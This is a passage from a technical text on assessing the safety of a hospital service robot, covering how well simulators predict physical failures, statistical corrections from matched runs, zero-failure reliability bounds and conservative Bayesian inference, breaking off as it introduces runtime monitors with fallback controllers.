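| Busy processor delays the command by 0.05 s | 5 |
| All three | −9 |

The robot still meets the requirement with any one of these differences, but with all three it breaches the requirement in an encounter where the simulated robot met it comfortably. The processor delay is easy to overlook because a simulator can stop its clock while the planner computes.

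People are harder to model than floors, and two simulators can give different estimates of danger because they model people's behavior differently. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared driving simulations in which other road users follow a fixed path with ones in which they react. For near-collisions at intersections (less than one second from impact), the correlation between the two was only about 0.43.

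### Why a realistic picture is not enough

The hospital's planner reads a laser scanner, so photorealistic walls would not change its input. Appearance matters more for a robot steered by camera images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained robot-arm controllers in simulation and found that better rendering improved their real performance more than better physics did, although rendering beyond medium quality added little. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that cruder rendering weakened the agreement between simulated and real test results, but concluded that visual quality was not the only cause of good agreement.

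Even a photorealistic simulator can be wrong about outcomes. In *GSWorld* (2025), two controllers succeeded in 50 and 55 percent of real trials but only 41 and 43.5 percent of simulated ones. The assessor therefore has to compare how the simulated and physical robots behave, because realistic images don't show how closely their behavior matches.

### Matched runs

The basic test of a simulator is to run the same scenarios in both worlds:

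1. Choose scenarios at random from two groups, those where the simulator predicts a breach and those where it predicts a safe run.
2. Reproduce each one on the physical robot with the same software, starting positions and speeds. A padded dummy on a motorised base can take the patient's place.
3. Apply the same definition of failure to both, and measure the physical run with instruments other than the robot's own sensors.
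4. Repeat some scenarios in both worlds to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
5. Compare the outcomes and the margins.

Comparing margins is useful even when no run fails. Suppose that in 20 matched runs the physical margin is on average 4 centimetres per second lower than the simulated one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per second. A simulated run then needs a margin of about 10 centimetres per second before the assessor can be fairly confident that the physical robot would pass.

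The assessor should report agreement on outcomes separately for predicted failures and predicted safe runs. If 1 scenario in 100 ends in failure, a simulator that never predicts failure will match the physical robot's outcome 99 percent of the time but miss every failure.

### The rover study

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, October 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. A neural network steered a small LeoRover robot around a track marked with coloured tape, using only camera images. A search algorithm generated disturbances, each made up of up to ten small patches of noise on the image, and the team tried 600 of them in the Gazebo simulator.

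They then picked 60 for the physical rover. Thirty had made the simulated rover leave the track, and these were split evenly between quick, medium and slow failures. The other 30 had seemed harmless and were split by how many pixels they changed. The team ran each disturbance once on the physical rover and compared the result with two simulator runs, which gave 120 comparisons:

| | Physical rover failed | Physical rover stayed on track | Total |
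|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicted failure | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulator predicted a safe run | 28 | 31 | 59 |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the simulator predicted:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{58}{58+3} = 0.95 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{58}{58+28} = 0.67$$

Only 3 of this simulator's 61 alarms were false, so an engineer can rely on it to find faults to fix. Its predictions of safety are too unreliable for an assessor to use as evidence, because 28 of the 59 runs it predicted would be safe (47 percent) failed on the physical rover.

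A single figure for overall agreement would hide this. The simulator's predictions were correct in 89 of 120 comparisons, or 74 percent. Predicting failure every time would have been correct in 86, or 72 percent.

The percentages are less certain than they would be with 120 independent comparisons, because each physical result counts twice and there are only 60 independent disturbances. If the 59 "safe" predictions were independent, the 95 percent interval around 47 percent would run from about 34 to 61 percent. With about 30 independent predictions, it would run from 28 to 66 percent.

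The sampling also affects the recall. Sohail and colleagues chose equal numbers of predicted failures and predicted safe runs, but in simulation the search typically produced about 70 percent failures. If the two error rates stayed the same, recall for that mix would be about 0.82. Neither figure applies to ordinary driving, because every test used an image that an algorithm had altered to confuse the network.

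Besides their physics, the two test set-ups differed in track layout and in how they defined failure. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The simulated rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the track. The physical one failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it. Sohail and colleagues suggest friction, lighting and sensor noise as reasons for the missed failures, but the tighter track could equally explain some of them. They changed the track to test whether the disturbances would work on another layout. The hospital should use the same layout in both tests, or it will not know whether to fix the simulator's physics or its map.

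Simulation preserved some information about severity. Among the 27 disturbances that caused failures both in simulation and on the physical robot, those that caused them sooner in simulation also tended to do so on the robot, with a correlation of 0.62. The reported p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to that correlation with 58 independent pairs. With 27 pairs, it would be about 0.0006, which is still strong evidence of a link.

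### An earlier study with a small car

Failures like the rover's had been missed before. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three steering networks on a one-sixteenth-scale car. They matched the simulation to the physical setup more closely than the rover study did, building the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and giving the simulated camera the same height, field of view and frame rate as the real camera.

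The researchers disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, in 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the physical car in 165 combinations, worse on the physical car in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. Of 86 runs that were safe in simulation, 25 (29 percent) failed on the physical car. The networks and simulators are now old, so these rates should not be treated as current, but the simulator again missed many real failures.

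Deliberate attacks on the networks had the opposite result. In 36 such tests, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one and did better in 16. Stocco and colleagues think noise in real images weakened the attacks. A simulator can therefore underestimate the effect of one kind of disturbance and overestimate the effect of another, so a correction measured on one kind may be wrong for another.

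The team trained a separate network for each world, so some of the difference may come from the training and not from the simulator. The distributions of steering commands in the two worlds were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths, so comparing only the software's output would have missed the difference.

The study did find a way to choose physical tests. The team measured how uncertain each network was during its safe simulated runs and selected the runs with above-average uncertainty for the physical car. The 42 selected runs included 21 of the 25 failures on the physical car. Skipping the other 44 would have cut the physical testing by about half and missed 4 failures, about a sixth of the total. The car's distance from the centre line, the nearest equivalent of a safety margin, did not help with the selection. The hospital should therefore check in its own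 matched runs whether a large simulated margin predicts a safe physical run.

### Robot arms and learned simulators

Most recent comparisons measure how often robot arms complete a task. The results provide little information about injuries, but they show how well simulators predict the behaviour of trained networks.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five networks, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, on nine tabletop tasks. It compared the networks' rankings in three simulators with their rankings on real arms, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlations for the three simulators were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means the same order. These figures are rough because two unrelated rankings of only five networks would have a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12 percent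 of the time.

The simulators also differed in which changes lowered performance the most. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by changes in layout. Only the best of the three simulators reproduced this order. In another, layout changes had the largest effect, so a developer who relied on it might have concentrated on the wrong weakness.

A world model is a newer kind of simulator, a network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement. Success rates in some world models correlate closely with success rates on the real robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six controllers, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of controller and task, compared with 0.33 for an earlier model. These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few points.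 With 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.83 to 0.99, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that telling two such correlations apart takes several hundred matched pairs.

A high correlation can also coexist with a large error. The line that fits *ProWorld*'s results is

$$y = 0.82x + 10.5$$

where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the predicted one, both in percent. A controller that never succeeds would get a predicted success rate of about 10 percent. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, it would have been 18 percent. This bias hardly matters for choosing the better of two controllers, but it does matter for deciding whether one of them is safe enough.

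*DreamTrue* (2026) describes one cause, which is that world models sometimes predict success for a grasp that failed. A model trained on hospital recordings, in which people nearly always avoid the robot, could similarly predict that a patient will step aside when the patient does not.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether seven world models reproduce how, where and when controllers fail. On one set of two-armed tasks, the models' predicted rates of planning and execution errors were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven, including the one that best tracked overall success, were poor at predicting which controllers fail at which stage of a task. The team also made small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that lowered a controller's success rate. The world models understated the drop in 95.2 percent of cases. That test compared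 them with a conventional simulator, not a real arm, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. But a model that underestimates the effect of small changes is poorly suited to finding the conditions in which a robot stops being safe.

### When the simulator disagrees with itself

A simulator can give different results when it runs the same scenario twice. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel as sources of this instability. The controller may also make random choices. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1 to 5 percent of its simulated driving tests whose results changed between runs.

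Discarding scenarios that pass one run and fail another is risky in a safety assessment. Scenarios with a margin close to zero are the most likely to do this, so the assessor would be discarding the cases nearest to danger. The assessor should instead estimate the probability of a breach from repeated runs. A scenario with a 10 percent chance of a breach on each run will pass two runs in a row 81 percent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breach.

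The rover's simulator also gave inconsistent results. It ran each disturbance twice, so consistent results would have produced an even number of predicted failures, but there were 61. The physical rover failed under 43 disturbances. If the 27 that failed "in both environments" are those that failed in both simulator runs, then 4 more failed in one simulator run and 12 passed both. On that reading, the result changed between simulator runs for at least 5 of the 60 disturbances, including at least one of the false alarms.

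Repeating the simulator runs would not have solved the main problem. On the same reading, 26 or 27 disturbances passed both simulator runs, and 12 of these still made the physical rover fail. That is about 45 percent, compared with 47 percent for single runs, so most of the missed failures came from differences between the simulated and physical set-ups rather than from chance.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two different simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This helps with errors specific to one simulator, but not if both leave out the same thing, such as a walking frame that the laser detects only in part.

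### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Once an assessor has matched runs, she can use them to correct the simulator's estimate. Suppose the manufacturer draws up a large set of difficult lobby meetings and wants to know the breach rate across the set. The simulator predicts a breach in 1,000 of 10,000 meetings drawn at random, or 10 percent. The assessor draws another 100 at random and runs each one both in simulation and on the physical robot:

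| | Physical breach | No physical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated breach | 9 | 2 |
| No simulated breach | 7 | 82 |

The physical robot had 16 breaches and the simulated one 11, so the simulator was 5 percentage points too low. Adding this to the 10 percent gives a corrected estimate of 15 percent. In symbols,

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

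where $f$ is 1 for a simulated breach and $y$ is 1 for a physical breach, $N$ is the number of extra simulated runs and $n$ the number of matched pairs. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and the second term is the rectifier.

The correction removes the simulator's average bias however bad the simulator is. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on the variances. The physical outcomes have a variance of 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.134. The differences $y_i - f_i$ have a variance of 0.09 − 0.05², or 0.0875. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore

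$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0875}{100} + \frac{0.09}{10{,}000}} \approx 3.0\%$$

compared with 3.7 percent for the physical runs alone. It would take about 150 physical runs without a simulator to match this. More simulation would barely help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 matched pairs. If the differences had varied more than the physical outcomes, the simulator would have made the estimate worse.

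*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives three requirements for a valid interval around such an estimate. The scenarios must be independent draws from the conditions of interest, the assessor must choose at random which of them to run on the physical robot, and the score must have known limits, such as 0 and 1. The paper's intervals are then valid for any number of physical runs, whereas a standard error is only an approximation when there are few. An assessor who chooses scenarios for the physical runs because they looked interesting in simulation violates the second requirement.

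A test of the method on a robot arm used 60 matched pairs. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 or 0.59, the method saved 20 to 25 percent of the physical trials. Dropping the hardest of the four starting positions for one controller reduced the correlation to about zero and eliminated the saving, although the robot and simulator were the same. The simulated scores distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict outcomes within the easy ones. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that a correction holds only for the controllers and conditions for which it was measured.

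The method of control variates avoids some of the harm a poor simulator can do. It multiplies every simulated result by a factor $\beta$, which shrinks towards zero when the simulator has little connection with reality. Luo and colleagues show that with the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the physical results and $\rho$ the correlation between physical and simulated ones. In the lobby example $\rho$ is 0.63, and the 100 pairs would be worth about 165 physical runs.

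Luo and colleagues found that the benefit of adding simulation to real tests varied widely. When they estimated a car's distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real drives plus simulation were as informative as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by less than half a percent. Parashar and colleagues use a similar correction to choose which tests to run next.

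Control variates have a weaker guarantee, because the assessor has to estimate the variance from the same few runs. When Badithela and colleagues used a simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. For a safety claim, the slightly wider interval with a proven guarantee is the better choice. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends such guarantees to tests that the assessor may stop at any time, for example after enough poor runs.

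None of these methods can confirm a very low breach rate with a few physical runs. Suppose the assessor draws 100 ordinary ward meetings and sees no breach in simulation or on the physical robot. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, which makes the simulator look perfect. But if the simulator missed physical breaches in 3 percent of meetings, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100. The limit in claim B is 1 in 40,000, which is 1,200 times lower than 3 percent. To rule out missed breaches at that rate with 95 percent confidence, she would need about 120,000 matched meetings without one. That would take 3,000 hours of driving, and if the robot had no breaches in that time, the physical runs alone would support claim B.

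## What failure-free operation proves

The figure of 3,000 breach-free hours that would support claim B comes from a general rule about failure-free records. The same rule gives the number of hours the fleet must run without a harmful contact before its record alone supports the top claim, which is fewer than 1 harmful contact per 100,000 hours.

### The zero-failure bound

Assume that harmful contacts happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that $t$ hours pass without one is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $r$, the assessor needs a record so long that a fleet with a rate of exactly $r$ would have had only a 5 percent chance of keeping it clean:

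$$e^{-rt} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

At the fleet's 2,400 hours a day, the rule gives these times:

| Claimed rate | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours (claim B, for breaches) | 3,000 | 30 hours of calendar time |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (the target) | 300,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (100 times stricter) | 30 million | 34 years |

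The assessor can also use the rule in reverse. After $t$ failure-free hours, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is $3/t$ per hour. A fleet that has logged 240,000 hours over 100 days without a contact has a bound of 1.25 per 100,000 hours, which is still too high.

Pooling hours from 200 robots shortens the test, but each robot runs for only 1,500 hours. If bumper padding hardens after 5,000 hours of use, the test will end too early to reveal any injuries that hardened padding causes.

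A safe fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. If the true rate is half the limit, the chance of completing 300,000 hours without a contact is only 22 percent. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance of at least one contact is 26 percent. An unsafe fleet usually fails early, but the assessor finds out only after a robot has hurt someone. At ten times the limit, the first contact comes after about four days on average.

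A fleet that passes a test at "95 percent confidence" can have a much lower than 95 percent probability of meeting its target. Suppose 100 manufacturers submit fleets, of which 10 never hurt anyone and 90 have an injury rate exactly at the limit. After 300,000 hours, the 10 harmless fleets have clean records, and so do 4 or 5 of the others. Nearly a third of the fleets that pass therefore do not meet the target. Their clean records are as long as those of the harmless fleets, so the probability an assessor assigns to a fleet meeting the target should also depend on what she had reason to believe before the test.

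### Records that contain failures

One contact does not end the assessment, but it makes it longer. With $k$ contacts in $t$ hours, the assessor looks for the rate at which so few contacts would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-rt}\,\frac{(rt)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

With $k = 0$ this is the zero-failure rule. For the hospital's target, the solutions are:

| Harmful contacts | Hours needed | Days for the fleet |
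|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 125 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 198 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 262 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 323 |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 125 clean days, has a contact on day 90 and then decides to extend the test to day 198. A fleet exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. If the operator allows a further extension after each contact, the chance keeps rising.

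### Why life-critical software is out of reach

The classic statement of the rule's limits is by two NASA engineers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 1 in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for a single failure:

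| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few for a reliable estimate, so a real test would take even longer. The same calculation for the hospital gives 500 hours per robot, or about six weeks. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for failure rates below 1 in 10 million hours, and the hospital's target allows a rate 100 times higher than that.

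Developers hoped to avoid the wait with reliability-growth models, which use the failures that occur during debugging to predict how reliable a program will be after the last repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after engineers removed 23 bugs. But they can't remove a bug until they find it, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the model fits perfectly through the last repair.

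One exception is a program that acts once a day and can be checked in a tenth of a second per case, which would need only 1.3 years of testing. Testing can't be shortened this way for a planner that chooses a command ten times a second.

For the hospital, a growth model is at least feasible. If each repair cut the contact rate to a quarter, the fleet would have 1 to 4 contacts per 100,000 hours just before the last repair, and the next contact would come after 10 to 42 days on average. This prediction would still be an extrapolation, and it would assume that the last repair worked.

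### What other evidence can add

If failure-free operation alone cannot support a very strict claim, other evidence is needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the other kinds of evidence in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and found that each adds less support than engineers tend to assume.

Repairing faults as they cause failures improves a program's reliability more and more slowly. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. The estimate had risen less than fourfold, while the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and gains less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair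 can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Engineers can be sure from operation that a repair hasn't done so only by running the repaired program for a long time.

A clean record says surprisingly little about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini showed that after $t_0$ clean hours

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

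A hospital fleet that has completed its 300,000 hours without a contact therefore has only an even chance of completing another 300,000 without one, and about a 1 in 4 chance of getting through the next year. A hospital manager who hears that the fleet "passed" should still expect a contact within the year. This is consistent with the 95 percent claim, because the target allows almost nine contacts a year.

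A manufacturer's good history has the same weakness. If its last $n$ products all met their targets, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Four successes in four earlier products give an estimated 83 percent chance that a new product will also succeed. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the new product comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

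Redundancy helps less than multiplying failure rates would suggest. Suppose the hospital robot has two separately developed detectors, and 2 percent of the people it meets are behind walking frames. Each detector misses half of those people and nobody else, so it misses 1 percent of people overall. If the misses were independent, both detectors would fail together in 1 meeting in 10,000. But both miss only people behind walking frames, so even if their misses are independent within that group, they fail together in 1 meeting in 200. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

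"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" concludes that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability an assessor can support, but not enough for the strictest requirements. To claim a rate of 1 failure in a million hours after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, the assessor must have believed almost all of the claim before the test.

### RAND's 275 million miles

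Self-driving cars made this problem familiar to the public. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure rule to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

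without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough for the same claim about injuries.

Measuring a rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an observer needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving, to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. By the same formula, the hospital would need to observe 96 harmful contacts to estimate its fleet's rate that precisely, which would take 11 years at the target rate.

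When the report appeared, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, which is 99 percent of RAND's figure. At the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, more than 4 million miles a week, the cars would have driven the rest within a week.

However, the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. RAND's rate for human drivers includes every death on the road, whoever caused it, so a fair count for driverless cars has to include crashes that another driver caused. Waymo's earlier update does ignore fault, but it puts serious and fatal injuries in one class, and the number of deaths does not follow from it. The answer depends heavily on that number:

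| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 275 million |
| 1 | 79% | 435 million |
| 2 | 57% | 578 million |

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars directly with human drivers. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, though Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, cautions that the result depends on the method.

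Software changes weaken the comparison further. The rule applies to one unchanging system, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers typically update their cars during road testing. If the current version had driven only the last 30 million miles, with no deaths, those miles alone would support an upper bound of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. Counting the earlier miles too requires an argument that the current version is no less safe than the previous ones.

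RAND's practical conclusion has held up. Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive this far before selling the cars, and Waymo reached that distance through its passenger service.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who has tested the hospital's planner, searched for its failures and read its safety case already has some idea of how often it fails. She can use Bayesian inference to combine that belief with the operating record. Normally she has to supply a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that she cannot justify.

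Conservative Bayesian inference asks her for less. She states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the worst prior that is consistent with them. In the simplest case she has a single belief, that the rate is at or below some engineering goal $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. She wants to claim, with confidence $c$, that the rate is below a looser limit $p$. The worst prior follows in three steps:

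1. A clean record of $t$ hours has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls as the rate $\lambda$ rises.
2. If the goal has been met, the record does least to confirm it when the rate is as high as the goal allows. All of $\theta$ therefore sits at $\varepsilon$.
3. The remaining $1 - \theta$ could lie anywhere above $\varepsilon$. It does most harm just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as it can be.

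By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after $t$ clean hours is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)e^{-pt}}$$

Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

For the hospital, $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and $c$ is 0.95. Suppose the manufacturer aimed for a rate of 1 in a million:

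| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean hours needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 | 35 |
| 50% | 327,000 | 136 |
| 10% | 571,000 | 238 |

The formula and the zero-failure rule require the same number of hours when the assessor's prior confidence is about 56 percent. If she is less confident, she needs more hours than the rule prescribes, because the worst-case prior puts all her doubt where failure-free hours do least to reduce it. At 95 percent the formula requires zero hours, so the claim rests entirely on her prior belief. No number of failure-free hours will support a claim stricter than the goal, because she has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

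Zhao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to RAND's question, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Prior confidence of 90 percent reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10 percent raised it to 476 million. The reduction disappears when the record includes deaths. With 43 deaths, an assessor who started out 90 percent confident needed 79 billion miles under the conservative method to support a death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation.

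The method is also easy to misuse, because the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in meeting the target can understate the residual risk. After 1,000 clean hours, the expected rate under the two-point prior above is about 2 contacts per million hours, well within the hospital's target of 10. If the prior instead places the doubtful 10 percent near a rate of 1 in 1,000 hours, the expected rate is 40 per million. Both priors fit the assessor's stated belief. After 83,000 clean hours the difference is almost gone, because such a high rate would almost certainly have produced a contact by then. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that a result is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical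 model.

### What could justify the prior

The 90 percent belief saves the hospital 217,000 hours, so the assessor should ask where it comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources: the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, the verification of simple safety subsystems, and simulated operation without failures.

The first source requires a lot of operating data. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90 percent confidence that a new product will meet the goal requires eight earlier products that all met it. If the goal is at most one failure per million hours, showing that one product met it takes 3 million failure-free hours. Eight products would need 24 million hours, over a hundred times the number of hours the prior would save. A manufacturer with many robots in use might have these records, but they would count only if those robots ran similar software and worked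 among similar people.

Verification is more promising for a robot whose safety depends mainly on a small, separate stop function. It is less promising here because the stop function relies on an unverified detector, and a patient can fall even if no part has failed.

Simulation helps little. At 40 meetings an hour, a rate of 1 contact in a million hours is 1 contact in 40 million meetings, which is far too rare for physical runs matched to the simulated ones to confirm.

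A prior of 90 percent is therefore hard to defend for this planner. The hospital should plan for at least 300,000 hours, though 83,000 might be enough for a much better-understood robot. The assessor should write down her prior before she sees the operating record, and she must not count the same hours in both the prior and the test.

### Hours that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that the hours of operation are independent of one another, which is doubtful in a hospital. All 200 robots run the same software. A test from April to August misses winter, when wet shoes soak the lobby floor, and an outbreak that closes the wards to visitors keeps most of the children away for weeks. The fleet's 300,000 hours may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent hours.

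Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, built doubt about whether runs are independent into conservative Bayesian inference. In their model, the probability of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident she is that runs are independent. In the worst case, all of a system's runs have the same outcome. Even an unsafe system could then plausibly have a long failure-free record, because success on the first run practically guarantees success on the rest.

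The effect is easy to reproduce for the hospital. Take the assessor with 90 percent prior confidence, and let her move 1 of the remaining 10 percentage points to the possibility that all hours turn out alike:

| Clean hours | Confidence if she is sure of independence | Confidence with 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 300,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
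| 3 million | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 5 million | over 99.9% | 38% |

Hours without a recorded contact support the safety claim at first, but after a few hundred thousand they begin to weaken it. A fleet with a true rate of one contact per million hours would probably have had one by 3 million hours, so failed contact sensors or a log that omits the busiest wards become more likely explanations for the absence of recorded contacts.

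At stricter confidence levels, a much smaller doubt about whether the tests are independent can matter. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the tests are known to be independent, the 99 percent upper bound on the system's failure probability is 0.000047. A 0.35 percent doubt about independence raises that bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

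An isolated failure partly removes the problem because it proves that the runs are not all alike. Confidence can then grow towards certainty again, although the test must run for many more hours. Confidence also stops collapsing if the software might be free of faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for the planner of a robot that moves among people. For the hospital, it is better to rule out specific alternative explanations for the lack of failures. Staff can press every robot's contact sensor each week and check that the log includes each ward, and the operator can spread the test over a winter.

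### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Operators often log that something failed without recording how. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined how this affects the safety claim, using the example of a self-driving car's monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compared an assessor who knows only the total number of failures with one who knows the number of each kind. For each assessor, they used the worst prior consistent with that assessor's beliefs.

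With no failures, the two assessors need the same number of correct decisions. After one failure, the assessor with the coarse record is more optimistic than the one with the detailed record, which shows the kind of failure. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. To regain the lost confidence, the assessor with the coarse record needed roughly 10 billion more, and the one with the detailed record needed 10 trillion. Under a weaker set of prior beliefs, no number of further correct decisions was enough for the assessor with the detailed record.

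A simplified hospital example shows why. Suppose a good fleet has 1 harmful contact per million hours and a bad one has 1 per 100,000, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that her fleet is good. Then a contact occurs. If the log records only "contact", the event is ten times as likely in a bad fleet, and she needs a record of about 339,000 hours with no second contact to be 95 percent sure that her fleet is good.

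Now suppose the log shows that the robot drove into someone. The assessor may be unable to rule out that in a good fleet nearly all contacts involve people leaning on a parked robot, and a robot drives into someone only once in a billion hours. In a bad fleet, every contact might be a robot driving into someone. The event is then 10,000 times as likely in a bad fleet, and she needs 1.1 million hours of operation. If she cannot rule out that robots in a good fleet never drive into anyone, a single such contact is enough to defeat her case.

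The assessor with the coarse log did use the worst prior, but for a model that treats all contacts as the same. When detail is missing, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures into kinds and use the lowest result. This is safe but may leave the operator unable to claim anything, so it is better to record the detail from the start. For each contact, the hospital should log what the robot and the person were doing. When a robot stops for someone, the hospital should also keep the sensor data from just before the stop, because a safe outcome does not show whether the stop was necessary.

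## Monitoring the controller while it runs

Claim C in the hospital's safety case is that at most 1 breach in 100 ends in a harmful contact. The evidence for this has to come from a second component that detects the dangerous command and stops the robot in time, rather than from the planner, because a breach by definition means the planner has failed.

### Propose, check and take over

In each control cycle, the heuristic controller proposes a command, and a runtime monitor checks whether the robot could still reach a safe state after carrying it out. If it could, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. For the hospital robot, the fallback brakes along the current line. The heuristic controller regains control when the danger has passed.

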